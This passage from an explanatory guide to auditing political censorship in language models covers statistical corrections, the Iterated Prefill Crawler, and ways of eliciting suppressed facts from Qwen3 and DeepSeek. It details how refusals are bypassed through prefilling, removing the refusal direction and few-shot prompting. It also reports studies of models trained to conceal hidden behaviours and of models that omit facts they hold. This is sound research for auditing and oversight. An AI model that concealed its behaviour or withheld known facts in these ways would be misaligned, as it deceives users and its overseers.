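The same problem affects comparisons between models from different countries. Yang and colleagues collected 21,708 answers from nine models, only two of them from outside China. Counting each answer as one observation made the difference between Chinese and other models look overwhelming. When the researchers instead counted each model as one observation and corrected for the number of tests, the difference was no longer significant.

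### Testing many topics at once

Auditors often test each topic separately to find out which ones a model omits. If they test 200 topics at the 5% level and the model treats all of them normally, they should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms, so a list of ten "censored" topics could be entirely due to chance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of false alarms among the topics an auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold:

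threshold for rank r = (r ÷ number of tests) × q

Here q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept, which is the average share of reported topics that are false alarms. With 200 topics and q at 5%, the threshold is 0.00025 for the smallest p-value, 0.0005 for the next and 0.003 for the twelfth. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold and reports that topic and every topic with a smaller p-value.

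Suppose the twelfth p-value is 0.0029, which is below its threshold, and every later one is above its threshold. The auditor reports the first 12 topics. If the eleventh p-value is 0.0028, it is above its threshold of 0.00275, but the auditor still reports that topic because the twelfth passed.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can shorten a list of significant differences considerably. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compares acceptance rates for 146 research topics. Without a correction, 59 topics differed significantly from the average. The number fell to 49 with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and to 19 with the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Holm correction makes sense if an auditor plans to accuse a developer over a single topic, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually more useful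 for choosing which topics to investigate further.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the procedure's guarantee does not hold for every kind of dependence between the tests. Topics in an audit can be related, for example because several share control prompts. A more cautious version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, works under any dependence and kept 31 of the 146 research topics.

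The auditor has to count every test, including the ones that found nothing. Someone who tries 200 topics in three languages has run 600 tests, and reporting only the language with the most striking results would invalidate the correction for multiple tests. The procedure covers only topics on the auditor's list, so the auditor needs other methods to estimate how many avoided topics the list leaves out.

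Using too few prompts per topic can also hide a clear difference. Suppose the auditor writes ten matched pairs for each of 200 topics, and on one topic the model refuses all ten sensitive prompts and none of the controls. The McNemar p-value is about 0.002, far above the threshold of 0.00025 for the smallest p-value in the list. The procedure would report that topic only if at least eight topics had p-values that small. With 13 pairs per topic, a topic with the same pattern could pass by itself.

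## How can an auditor find avoided topics that are on no list?

Every test described so far starts from a list of topics that somebody already suspected. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions about each of 12 subjects known to be sensitive in China, and built their test from that pool. Even with accurate scoring, such a test can't reveal an avoided subject outside its list, or an unexpected refusal like DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Great Wall.

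An auditor can get the model to propose topics, then check which of them it refuses. Asking the model directly what it won't discuss may miss some, because a model that avoids a subject may also avoid naming it.

### Prefilling

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, or of the reasoning that comes before it, and the model continues from there. Refusals usually begin in the first few words, so a model given a cooperative opening will often go on to answer. Auditors use prefilling both to recover facts about a known topic and to get the model to list avoided topics they don't yet know about.

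Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its responses. For closed models, this depends on the provider. In 2025, Anthropic's API allowed it, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not.

Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, tested DeepSeek-R1 within days of its release. They asked about the Tiananmen protests and began the model's reasoning with a statement that certain subjects were off limits. In English, the model continued with a list that started with Tiananmen, which the question had already mentioned, and included Falun Gong and independence for Taiwan, Tibet and Hong Kong. In Chinese, it listed broad categories, such as misconduct by the Chinese government.

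A list like this is only a set of suggestions. The opening implies that forbidden topics exist, and a model trained on news articles about Chinese censorship could produce plausible ones whether or not it refuses to discuss them. Rager and Bau warned that they did not yet understand how the lists related to the model's behaviour.

### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* by testing every suggestion. Their program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, works rather like a search engine's web crawler, which follows links from page to page.

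A crawl starts with one generic phrase, "a sensitive topic". The program asks the model about it, prefills an opening that introduces a list of subjects to avoid, and keeps only the first ten terms the model writes, because longer lists tended to be repetitive.

The program then removes duplicates. It translates Chinese terms into English and converts each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new term's embedding is too close to an earlier one's, the program drops the new term. The researchers chose the cut-off for closeness using 154 pairs of terms they had labelled by hand.

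The program then tests whether the model refuses the new term, without using prefilling. The model writes six requests for help with the term, and the program sends them back as ordinary questions. If the model refuses to write or answer at least three of the six, the program counts the term as refused and adds it to the pool. It then picks a term from the pool at random to start the next round. Related terms tend to lead to one another, so the crawl spreads from each subject to related ones.

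An earlier version of the test asked a fixed question about each term, such as what the model thought of it. This caught subjects like fraud but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as a question that lacks essential details.

Six requests per term is a small sample. If the results are independent and a model refuses half of all requests about a subject, the test will miss that subject about one time in three. If it refuses one in five, the test will still list the subject about one time in ten. The wording of the requests also matters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that an automated search for new wordings overcame the great majority of Chinese-developed models' initial refusals in English. An auditor should therefore retest important terms with more requests.

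After the crawl, the program ranks the refused terms. It repeatedly shows the model two terms, asks which is more sensitive, and turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The rankings were fairly stable when the researchers changed the random pairings, with an average agreement of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They do not measure how often the model refuses each term. Finally, a judge model groups the terms into topics, because no single cut-off had removed all the duplicates.

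### A check against known training data

Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose forbidden topics were already known because its developers had published its safety training data. The data covers 36 kinds of request. The researchers compared the crawler with asking the model directly what it refuses.

| Kind of request | In the safety data | Found by asking | Found by the crawler |
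|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or private content, misinformation and similar | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests the model cannot carry out | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 30 |

The crawler found 83% of the known topics, compared with 77% for asking. The paper's abstract gives the crawler's total as 31 topics, but the categories add up to 30. The paper lists six topics that neither method found.

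The crawler found every topic that direct questions found and only two more, so the exact McNemar test uses just those two topics and gives a p-value of 0.5. Direct questions also needed fewer prompts. The result is reassuring about broad safety topics, but Tulu-3's data has no category for censored political events. A category such as "violence and physical harm" is also much broader than a single protest or dissident, and probably easier to find.

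### Crawls of models with secret training data

Rager and colleagues then crawled Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1-1776. All four refused requests about subjects such as cyberattacks, human trafficking and weapons, and they differed most on politics. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused requests in every category the researchers considered sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights, protests and COVID-19. Llama and Claude answered most such requests.

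Prefilling made a clear difference with DeepSeek-R1-70B, where directly asking the model which topics it refused did not reveal its political censorship. This difference is better evidence for the crawler than the small gain on Tulu-3.

The DeepSeek result seems to conflict with earlier evidence, because DeepSeek-R1-70B is one of the distilled models, which censored almost none of Naseh and colleagues' English prompts. The two studies measured different things, since a crawl looks for refusals and follows them to related subjects. It can find a refusal in every category even if refusals are rare overall, so an auditor can't use the number of topics it finds to estimate how often users will meet one. Language may also matter, since the crawler writes its test requests in Chinese when a term contains Chinese characters, and a smaller distilled model in Frank's tests refused questions only in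 Chinese. The crawling paper is also inconsistent about whether its copy of DeepSeek was quantised.

The raw lists are messy. DeepSeek's includes Xi Jinping, negative comments about Chinese leaders and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but also "chicken soup or false information" and a complete refusal message that the program wrongly recorded as a topic. Llama's includes "horses", an automatic mistranslation of a Chinese word that is short for "Trojan horse", a kind of malicious software. Other entries in Llama's list concern race, religious conflict and LGBTQ+ subjects, so a crawl can also suggest omissions to investigate in an American model.

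The position of the prefilled words affects what a crawl finds. In a comparison of five positions on R1-1776, placing the words at the start of the reasoning worked best, finding 16 of 17 groups of topics. It missed only historical events in China, which some of the other positions found. An auditor looking for political omissions should therefore try more than one position.

The crawler in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* finds only topics that a model can put into words, as Rager and colleagues note on the project page. A model may refuse every question about an event but never list it as forbidden.

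The crawler's test counts refusals, so it also misses soft omissions and narrative steering, and a crawl of Qwen3.5 might report almost no political topics. An auditor could keep the crawler's first two stages and replace the refusal test with a measure of fact coverage. This would require a fact list for each new term, and writing the lists by hand would be slow. Casademunt and colleagues drew up their lists from an uncensored model's 20 answers to each question, and a program could do the same for each term as the crawl finds it. The lists would then lack any fact that the uncensored model leaves out.

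### Empty reasoning before refusals

When DeepSeek-R1-70B refused a request, its reasoning usually ended as soon as it began. Naseh and colleagues saw the same pattern in the full R1. Rager and colleagues call it "thought suppression", but the missing reasoning does not establish that the model has information it is withholding.

The researchers used a balanced set of 300 responses from the crawl to test whether empty reasoning reliably indicates refusal. Empty reasoning preceded 96% of the refusals (recall), but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals (precision).

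If the set had 150 refusals and 150 other answers, about 144 of the refusals and 96 of the other answers had empty reasoning. Some of those 96 were short replies to harmless requests, and others were longer answers that followed official Chinese positions. By looking for empty reasoning, an auditor can therefore find some steered answers that a refusal count would miss, but has to read the answers to tell the steered ones from the harmless ones.

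Rager and colleagues also tested whether empty reasoning causes refusals. They forced the model's reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered, and it refused only three, including one about types of tea. They then compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer. The gap between the two was about 3.4 times as large with empty reasoning, which the researchers interpret as a greater tendency to refuse. The ratio alone can't show this, because a larger gap would make a refusal less likely if "Okay" scored higher in both cases.

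Adding reasoning has a much stronger effect than removing it. The full R1 answered nearly all the prompts it had censored once Naseh and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning. The model may have learned empty reasoning and refusal together, as a single response to certain topics, which would explain both results. Removing the reasoning when the question is about tea would then do little, because tea is not one of those topics.

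### A censored copy of an uncensored model

Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's model to remove its political censorship, and the company's own fixed set of test questions suggested that this had worked. Rager and colleagues crawled two copies of the resulting 70-billion-parameter model, one storing each weight in 16 bits and the other in 8. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests, while the 8-bit copy produced empty reasoning and a stock refusal. The researchers saw similar differences in English and Chinese.

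Rounding is a possible reason. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so quantisation moves each weight to the nearest available one. If the retraining changed many weights by less than the gap between adjacent values, rounding could undo part of the change. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The difference affected Perplexity's customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API was running the quantised version, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

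Perplexity's fixed test missed this problem mainly because the company ran the test on a different copy of the model. One question about Tiananmen, sent to the 8-bit copy, would have exposed it. Rager and colleagues present the finding as a case where a crawl revealed what a fixed test had missed, but it is a stronger argument for auditing the exact version that people use than for crawling.

### Estimating what a crawl missed

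For most models nobody outside the company has a list like Tulu-3's, so the auditor can't calculate recall. A method from ecology, called capture-recapture, offers a rough substitute. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second sample and count how many have marks. An auditor can do the same with two crawls:

estimated total = topics in crawl A × topics in crawl B ÷ topics in both

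Suppose the first crawl finds 40 refused topics, the second finds 35, and 28 appear in both. The second crawl therefore found 70% of the first crawl's topics. If it also found 70% of all the refused topics, the total is 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50. The two crawls together found 47 different topics, so about three are missing. Chance affects the overlap, and a standard formula gives a 95% interval for the total that extends to about 54.

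The calculation assumes that the crawls are independent, meaning that the second crawl is no more likely to find a topic the first one found than a topic it missed. Two crawls that use the same method break this assumption. Suppose a model refuses 100 topics but can name only 50 of them when prefilled. If the first crawl finds 80% of those 50 topics and the second finds 70%, they will find 40 and 35 topics, with about 28 in common. The estimate is again 50, although the true number is 100. More crawls of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 50.

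The Tulu-3 results are a real example of this. Direct questions found 28 topics, and the crawler found those 28 and two more. The formula gives 28 × 30 ÷ 28 = 30, which implies that nothing is missing, but the safety data covers 36 topics, six of which both methods missed. Both methods depend on the model listing its own forbidden topics.

The estimate can also be too high. Crawls in English and Chinese may cover different subjects, which reduces the overlap. Careless matching also reduces it. If the auditor fails to recognise four of the 28 shared topics because the crawls worded them differently, the estimate rises from 50 to 58.

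The auditor can get a better second sample with a method that does not depend on the model naming topics, such as asking about subjects drawn at random from an encyclopedia. Suppose this finds 20 refused topics, 12 of which the first crawl had also found. The crawl's recall is then about 60%, and since it found 40 topics, the estimated total is about 67. The encyclopedia may also have gaps, but they are less likely to match the crawler's.

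### Automated searches from 2026

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search that does not need prefilling. The paper studies unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget chosen information. Many unlearning methods teach the model to refuse, which leaves a pattern that an outsider can look for.

The program Targeted Active Search combines a pool of names with a set of question forms. It keeps a running estimate of how likely each name is to draw a refusal and asks mostly about the names with the highest estimates, but it also tries names it has little evidence about. If a question form draws refusals for almost every name, the program gives it less weight. At the end, it asks the same number of questions about each leading candidate, because models often refuse questions about people or companies connected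 to the forgotten one.

One benchmark combined 223 names with 3,606 question forms, which made 804,138 possible questions. With 5,000 questions, the search identified the forgotten name in every run, while choosing questions at random succeeded in 18.5% of runs. The search also found 87% of the forgotten questions on average, but only 58% of the questions it listed were in fact forgotten.

An auditor could fill the pool with thousands of names from an encyclopedia without suspecting any of them in advance, but the search would miss any topic not in the pool. The tests were also easier than a real audit. In the main experiments, the researchers made small models forget a single name or pair of names, whereas a censored model may avoid hundreds of topics. The search also relies on refusals, so it would miss topics on which a model gives the official account.

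Other researchers have had an AI agent run the whole investigation. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then training it not to admit the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

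With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it prefill answers left the rate at about 35%. When a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and prefills and returned all the answers, the rate rose to 51.6%. Prefilling seems to help most when a program uses it many times in different ways, as the crawler does.

The improvement came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The gains were smaller for models that had learned from example conversations, and these gains largely disappeared after the strongest training against disclosure. None of the 14 behaviours came from a real developer's censorship, but the result matters for the crawler, which also depends on a model disclosing what it avoids. Rager and Bau acknowledged that publishing such methods lets developers train against them. Searches of a model's activations may be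 harder to defeat this way, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that topics politically sensitive in China stood out in Qwen2.5 but not in a Llama-2 control.

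## Does the model know what it leaves out?

After finding a topic that a model avoids, an auditor tests whether the model has the missing facts by trying to draw them out, which researchers call elicitation. If the model states the facts after a change that did not itself supply them, the omission is suppression. If every attempt fails, the model may never have learned the facts, or it may have learned to withhold them in a way that these methods don't overcome.

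An auditor can test what a model knows using the definition in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which counts a model as believing a statement if the prompt contains clear evidence for it, if the model must have learned it to do well in training, or if the model asserts it once someone removes a pressure to say the opposite. Without the training data, an auditor has to rely mainly on removing the pressure. This is hard with a censored model because the pressure is built into the weights, so the auditor can't remove it by deleting a phrase from the prompt.

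### Facts in the reasoning but not in the answer

An auditor can search a model's visible reasoning for facts its answer leaves out. Qiu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They also wrote 20 comparison prompts unrelated to China, on topics such as global warming and the 2022 leak from the Nord Stream gas pipeline.

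Only 12 of the 646 prompts produced no answer. DeepSeek's API rejected four with the error "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank reply to the other eight. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, not a local copy of the weights, so a filter may have caused these failures.

For the other replies, they counted how many of the topic's words appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance score = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

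If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer contains one, the score is 25. A score of zero means the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer never did, which happened with 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%). Omissions and blocks together were most common for legal institutions, politics and historical events, and the researchers found none for technology or the environment.

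None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero. That is weak evidence by itself, because if 11% of topics scored zero, a set of 20 would still contain no zeros about 9% of the time. The comparison topics also typically scored higher, and this difference was statistically significant.

To see which themes disappeared, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have written. Words that often appeared only in V3's version included "government", "leader", "people" and "data" on general issues, and "transparency", "policy" and "fact" on specific events. R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3, and both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The researchers conclude that R1 suppresses references to accountability and sometimes adds propaganda language.

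These word lists are less convincing than the 72 zeros. On both general issues and specific events, the word most often missing was "comment", followed by "dimension", with "objective" also near the top. The prompt had asked R1 to comment, so its reasoning probably repeated that word and outlined an objective answer covering several dimensions. V3 was given only this reasoning and may have copied the planning language into its answer.

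Even the zeros do not show that R1 had information it withheld. The topic words came from the prompt, so R1 could have put them in its reasoning just by restating the question. An auditor has to look for facts in the reasoning that were not in the question.

### Is visible reasoning a fair record?

A model's reasoning often contains things that it leaves out of its answer. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), researchers told models to write placeholders instead of sensitive details such as an address. The models still used at least one of these details in their reasoning between 19% and 78% of the time. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example closer to a political omission. In its reasoning, a model settles on a list of five influential scientists "without Einstein". In its answer, it presents the five as chosen for their discoveries and does not mention leaving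 Einstein out.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models mentioned a hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answer text. Young added misleading hints to exam questions and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer text. The reverse happened in 0.5%. DeepSeek-R1 left the hint out of its answer text in this way in 23.7% of its cases, the second-lowest rate of the 12 models.

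In 11.8% of cases, the words appeared in neither place, although the model had followed the hint. The keyword search may have missed some acknowledgments that used other words, but it seems that information can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Young's percentages are for hints in a prompt, so they don't measure how often a model's reasoning reveals a fact it learned in training.

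Censorship can affect the reasoning too. On the 19 historical topics in Qiu and colleagues' set, R1's answers closely resembled those V3 wrote from R1's reasoning, yet about a quarter of these topics drew censored replies. The researchers suggest R1 may already have moved away from the question while reasoning. R1 also often leaves its reasoning empty on censored topics, so an auditor has no reasoning to examine in those cases.

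Later models may reveal less in their reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention many incidents in which developers accidentally put pressure on a model's reasoning during training, which could teach the model to leave penalised content out of its reasoning. A specific, correct fact in the reasoning is therefore about as good evidence of knowledge as one in an answer, but a fact's absence from the reasoning is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

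### Recovering facts from Qwen3

In March 2026, Casademunt and colleagues released a much more direct test that checks for particular facts. They studied two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Hong Kong and the treatment of the Uyghurs.

Qwen3-32B answered each of 960 candidate questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions, limiting the number from each topic. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

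To collect the facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, which they consider reliable on these topics, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single facts. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped any fact that appeared fewer than three times in the 20 answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked whether the facts were true. More than 1,500 facts remained. For example, one fact for a question about why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 is that he was a main drafter of Charter 08, a manifesto calling for democratic freedoms.

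Some elicitation methods change only the prompt. The auditor can use the system prompt to tell the model to be honest, or use few-shot prompting, which places 16 questions and the model's own truthful answers before the sensitive question. Other methods change where the model starts writing. The auditor can prefill the model's answer or the user's next message, or drop the chat template so that the model continues an ordinary document instead of replying to a user.

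The remaining methods change the model itself. Steering changes the activations by adding a direction associated with true statements. Another method removes the refusal direction. Honesty fine-tuning trains the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

Each model answered every question ten times. In the table, a fact counts as recovered if Gemini 3 Flash judged that more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

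| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No elicitation | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Prefilled user message | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| System prompt asking for honesty | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Prefilled answer | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Steering | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| No chat template | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9% | 49.7% |

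Fine-tuning the smaller model on unrelated honesty data raised its share of recovered facts from 26.5% to 73.2%. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, had less room to improve because repeating a question already brought out many of the facts. A single ordinary answer contained 44.9% of the facts on average and ten together contained 68.8%, so one evasive reply is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

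Prefilling the user's message made both models worse. The smaller one usually stopped after a few words, and the larger one often wrote another censored answer.

Several methods seem to work by weakening the model's tendency to withhold information rather than by making it more honest. Few-shot prompting helped even when the example conversations were random chats unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the models' censorship training may have covered single questions better than long conversations. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped, though less than fine-tuning on honesty data.

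The researchers then tried few-shot prompting and dropping the chat template on three much larger open-weight models. With the better of the two methods for each model, the share of facts recovered rose from 26.1% to 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, from 41.3% to 91.7% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 39.5% to 80.5% for Qwen3.5-397B. None of the methods eliminated false answers.

### Could the facts have come from somewhere else?

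Choosing questions that a model answers badly selects both topics it censors and topics it knows little about, so low scores without elicitation don't show suppression. Facts recovered through elicitation show suppression unless the model guessed them or learned them during the test. The researchers generated new answers for every row of the table, including the one without elicitation, so bad luck in the first five answers can't explain the improvement.

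The percentages can't be used to estimate how much Qwen3 suppresses about China in general, because the 90 selected questions over-represent false answers and under-represent refusals and soft omissions. GPT-4.1 gave a refusal 50 points out of 100 and did not count omissions as errors, so the lowest scores went to answers that stated something false.

Guessing is a more serious problem. A question about how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions suggests that those traditions have suffered. The document that replaced the chat template gave a stronger hint by describing a censored answer and then introducing an unbiased one. A model could invent plausible criticism of the Chinese government, and some of it would match the list. Of the listed facts, it is easy to guess that videos of a 2019 police operation in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely on social media, but much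 harder to guess that Falun Gong's founder, Li Hongzhi, left China in 1996.

An auditor can reduce this problem by reporting names, dates and numbers separately from general statements, and by running the same elicitation on invented events. If a model readily describes arrests and a cover-up at a protest that never happened, similar statements about a real protest are weak evidence of knowledge.

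The fact list also depends on other models. It came from GPT-4.1-mini's own answers, so that model's score of 97.8% on it is unsurprising. Qwen3 gets no credit for any fact missing from those answers. Gemini both checked the facts and scored the answers, so an error it shares with GPT-4.1-mini could count as a recovered fact if Qwen3 repeats it.

Fine-tuning raises a further doubt because it can teach a model new facts. Casademunt and colleagues answer that none of their elicitation training data concerned the sensitive topics. In the dataset behind the 73.2% result, a model gives an honest or deceptive answer about something else and is then trained to say truthfully whether that answer was honest. Qwen3-32B wrote these examples, so the facts can't have come from a Western model's text. Data from Qwen models generally worked better than similar data from Anthropic's Claude.

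One of their control experiments complicates this slightly. Training Qwen3 on a standard set of chat examples with answers from a Western model made it more truthful, but training it on the same questions with DeepSeek's answers did not. The researchers suggest that the Western model's answers may have moved Qwen3 towards non-Chinese values. Such a shift could change which account of an event the model prefers, but it could not supply the year Li Hongzhi left the country. The smaller model also produced 60.9% of the facts when the researchers dropped the chat template, which involved no further training.

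An auditor can avoid invented text altogether by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a true sentence and to false ones. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) did this for 31 facts with Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B before post-training. The false sentences followed official Chinese accounts. One described the 1989 gathering in Tiananmen Square as a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully.

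Qwen3-8B-Base gave the true sentence the highest probability for eight of nine neutral facts. For example, it gave the statement that the government deployed military forces against protesters in 1989 about 60 million times the probability of the best false alternative. For provocative facts, the true sentence had the highest probability only one time in five.

Sanchez interprets this drop as suppression that increases as the wording becomes more provocative. But the facts being tested also change between levels. The provocative sentence about Tiananmen is about China censoring discussion of the massacre, and a model could have learned about the shootings without learning about the censorship. The score also adds up the probabilities of every word, which penalizes longer sentences. The eight successes are good evidence that the model learned those facts, but the failures could be due to suppression,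 ignorance or the scoring method.

### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

Recognising a falsehood is easier than stating the missing fact, so it is another way to test a model that keeps giving false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked it whether they were accurate. For comparison, GPT-4.1-mini judged the same answers.

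Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and passed 91.7% of its truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86.3%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8% on the same answers. In the test of the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 83.2% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.3%. The description "nearly as well as an uncensored model" is therefore fair for Qwen3-32B but generous for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

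The wording of the request made a large difference. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they had just said anything inaccurate or biased, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy fell to 75.3%. The smaller model's fell to 34.4%, because it confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. An auditor who only asked for confessions could have concluded that this model can't tell the two apart.

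Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions to test six models in October 2026. They trained several kinds of probe, which are classifiers that read activations, on general examples of false statements. On every model except the smallest, each kind of probe had at least a 98% chance of scoring a false answer higher than a truthful one. They tested only clear cases, excluding any answer that a judge model rated between 10% and 90% likely to contain a falsehood.

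These results suggest that censored models contain some information about whether their answers are false. They do not show that a model contains each missing fact, because it might only be detecting the style of an official statement. Both tests check for false claims, so they can miss soft omissions.

### When the facts were never there

A model can also give a confident false answer because its training data lacked the true one. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained the model in *Introducing talkie* only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war. No elicitation method could recover a true account of the war from this model.

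A model may also omit something it saw in training but cannot recall, which is different from suppressing it or never having seen it. Partly for this reason, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses two tests on models trained on historical text, covering 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how improbable a description of each event is under each model, and it also asks the model about the event directly.

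To learn what elicitation returns when knowledge is absent, researchers need to control the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to a hazardous area of biology. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. They also took a model trained on unfiltered text and suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations on chosen subjects.

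The filtered and suppressed models looked similar in ordinary tests, since both did badly on questions about the missing biology. The researchers then trained both kinds on general Wikipedia text unrelated to that subject. The suppressed models soon began answering the biology questions again because they had learned the material earlier, but the filtered models, which had never learned it, did not improve. This training is the closest counterpart to Casademunt and colleagues' honesty fine-tuning.

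Another of their tests put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, because they lacked the facts but had not been trained to avoid the subject. An auditor could test a political omission the same way, by supplying a news report and asking about it. If the model still avoids the subject, it has probably learned to do so. A normal answer is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek-R1 summarised articles on subjects that it otherwise censored.

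O'Brien and colleagues also found that a score can rise without any hidden knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even after they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, altering the filtered models' activations improved their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on a version that hid the choices. They suspect that the models had become better at guessing. Lists of specific facts, like the ones for Qwen3, are less prone to this problem.

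The filtered models are small, and the experiment is about biology, so it can't show how completely a filter would remove a political event. Famous events come up in many unrelated web documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn from short passages within documents, so a filter that removes only whole documents on a subject may leave some of the facts behind.

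How quickly a model relearns a subject can provide further evidence. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model with suppressed knowledge returned to the level of an unfiltered model within 50 training steps, while a strictly filtered model needed 350. Such quick relearning gives an auditor good reason to suspect suppression.

Slow relearning is much weaker evidence of absence. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way of rescaling some of a model's weights that leaves its answers unchanged but makes it learn more slowly. The rescaling reversed which of two models relearned faster. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, in addition to filtering the documents, made the knowledge harder to acquire later than filtering alone did. A model may therefore resist relearning because of how its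 developer trained it, and not only because of what the training text lacked.

A failed recovery is stronger evidence that a fact is absent when the method more often recovers facts the model has. Suppose absence and suppression seem equally likely at first. If the method recovers 80% of suppressed facts, a failure raises the probability of absence to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If it recovers only 40%, the probability rises to 62.5%.

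An auditor can't assume that a success rate carries over from one model to another. Removing the refusal direction recovered 85.7% of the facts from Qwen3-32B but 42.5% from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Honesty fine-tuning showed that the smaller model could state at least 73.2% of them, so removing the refusal direction missed at least two fifths of the facts the model could state.

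## What can refusal directions and probes show inside the model?

Casademunt and colleagues recovered facts from Qwen3 partly by removing its refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. An auditor can also train a linear probe to detect from the activations whether a prompt concerns a sensitive topic. Both methods can give striking results that mean little, so an auditor needs controls to interpret them.

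### How to find and remove a direction

The auditor runs the model on some prompts it refuses and some it answers, and records the activations at one layer, usually just before the reply begins. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

Each activation in Qwen3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but this example uses only two. Suppose the activations average (4, 6) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered prompts. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 scales it to a length of 1, so v = (0.6, 0.8).

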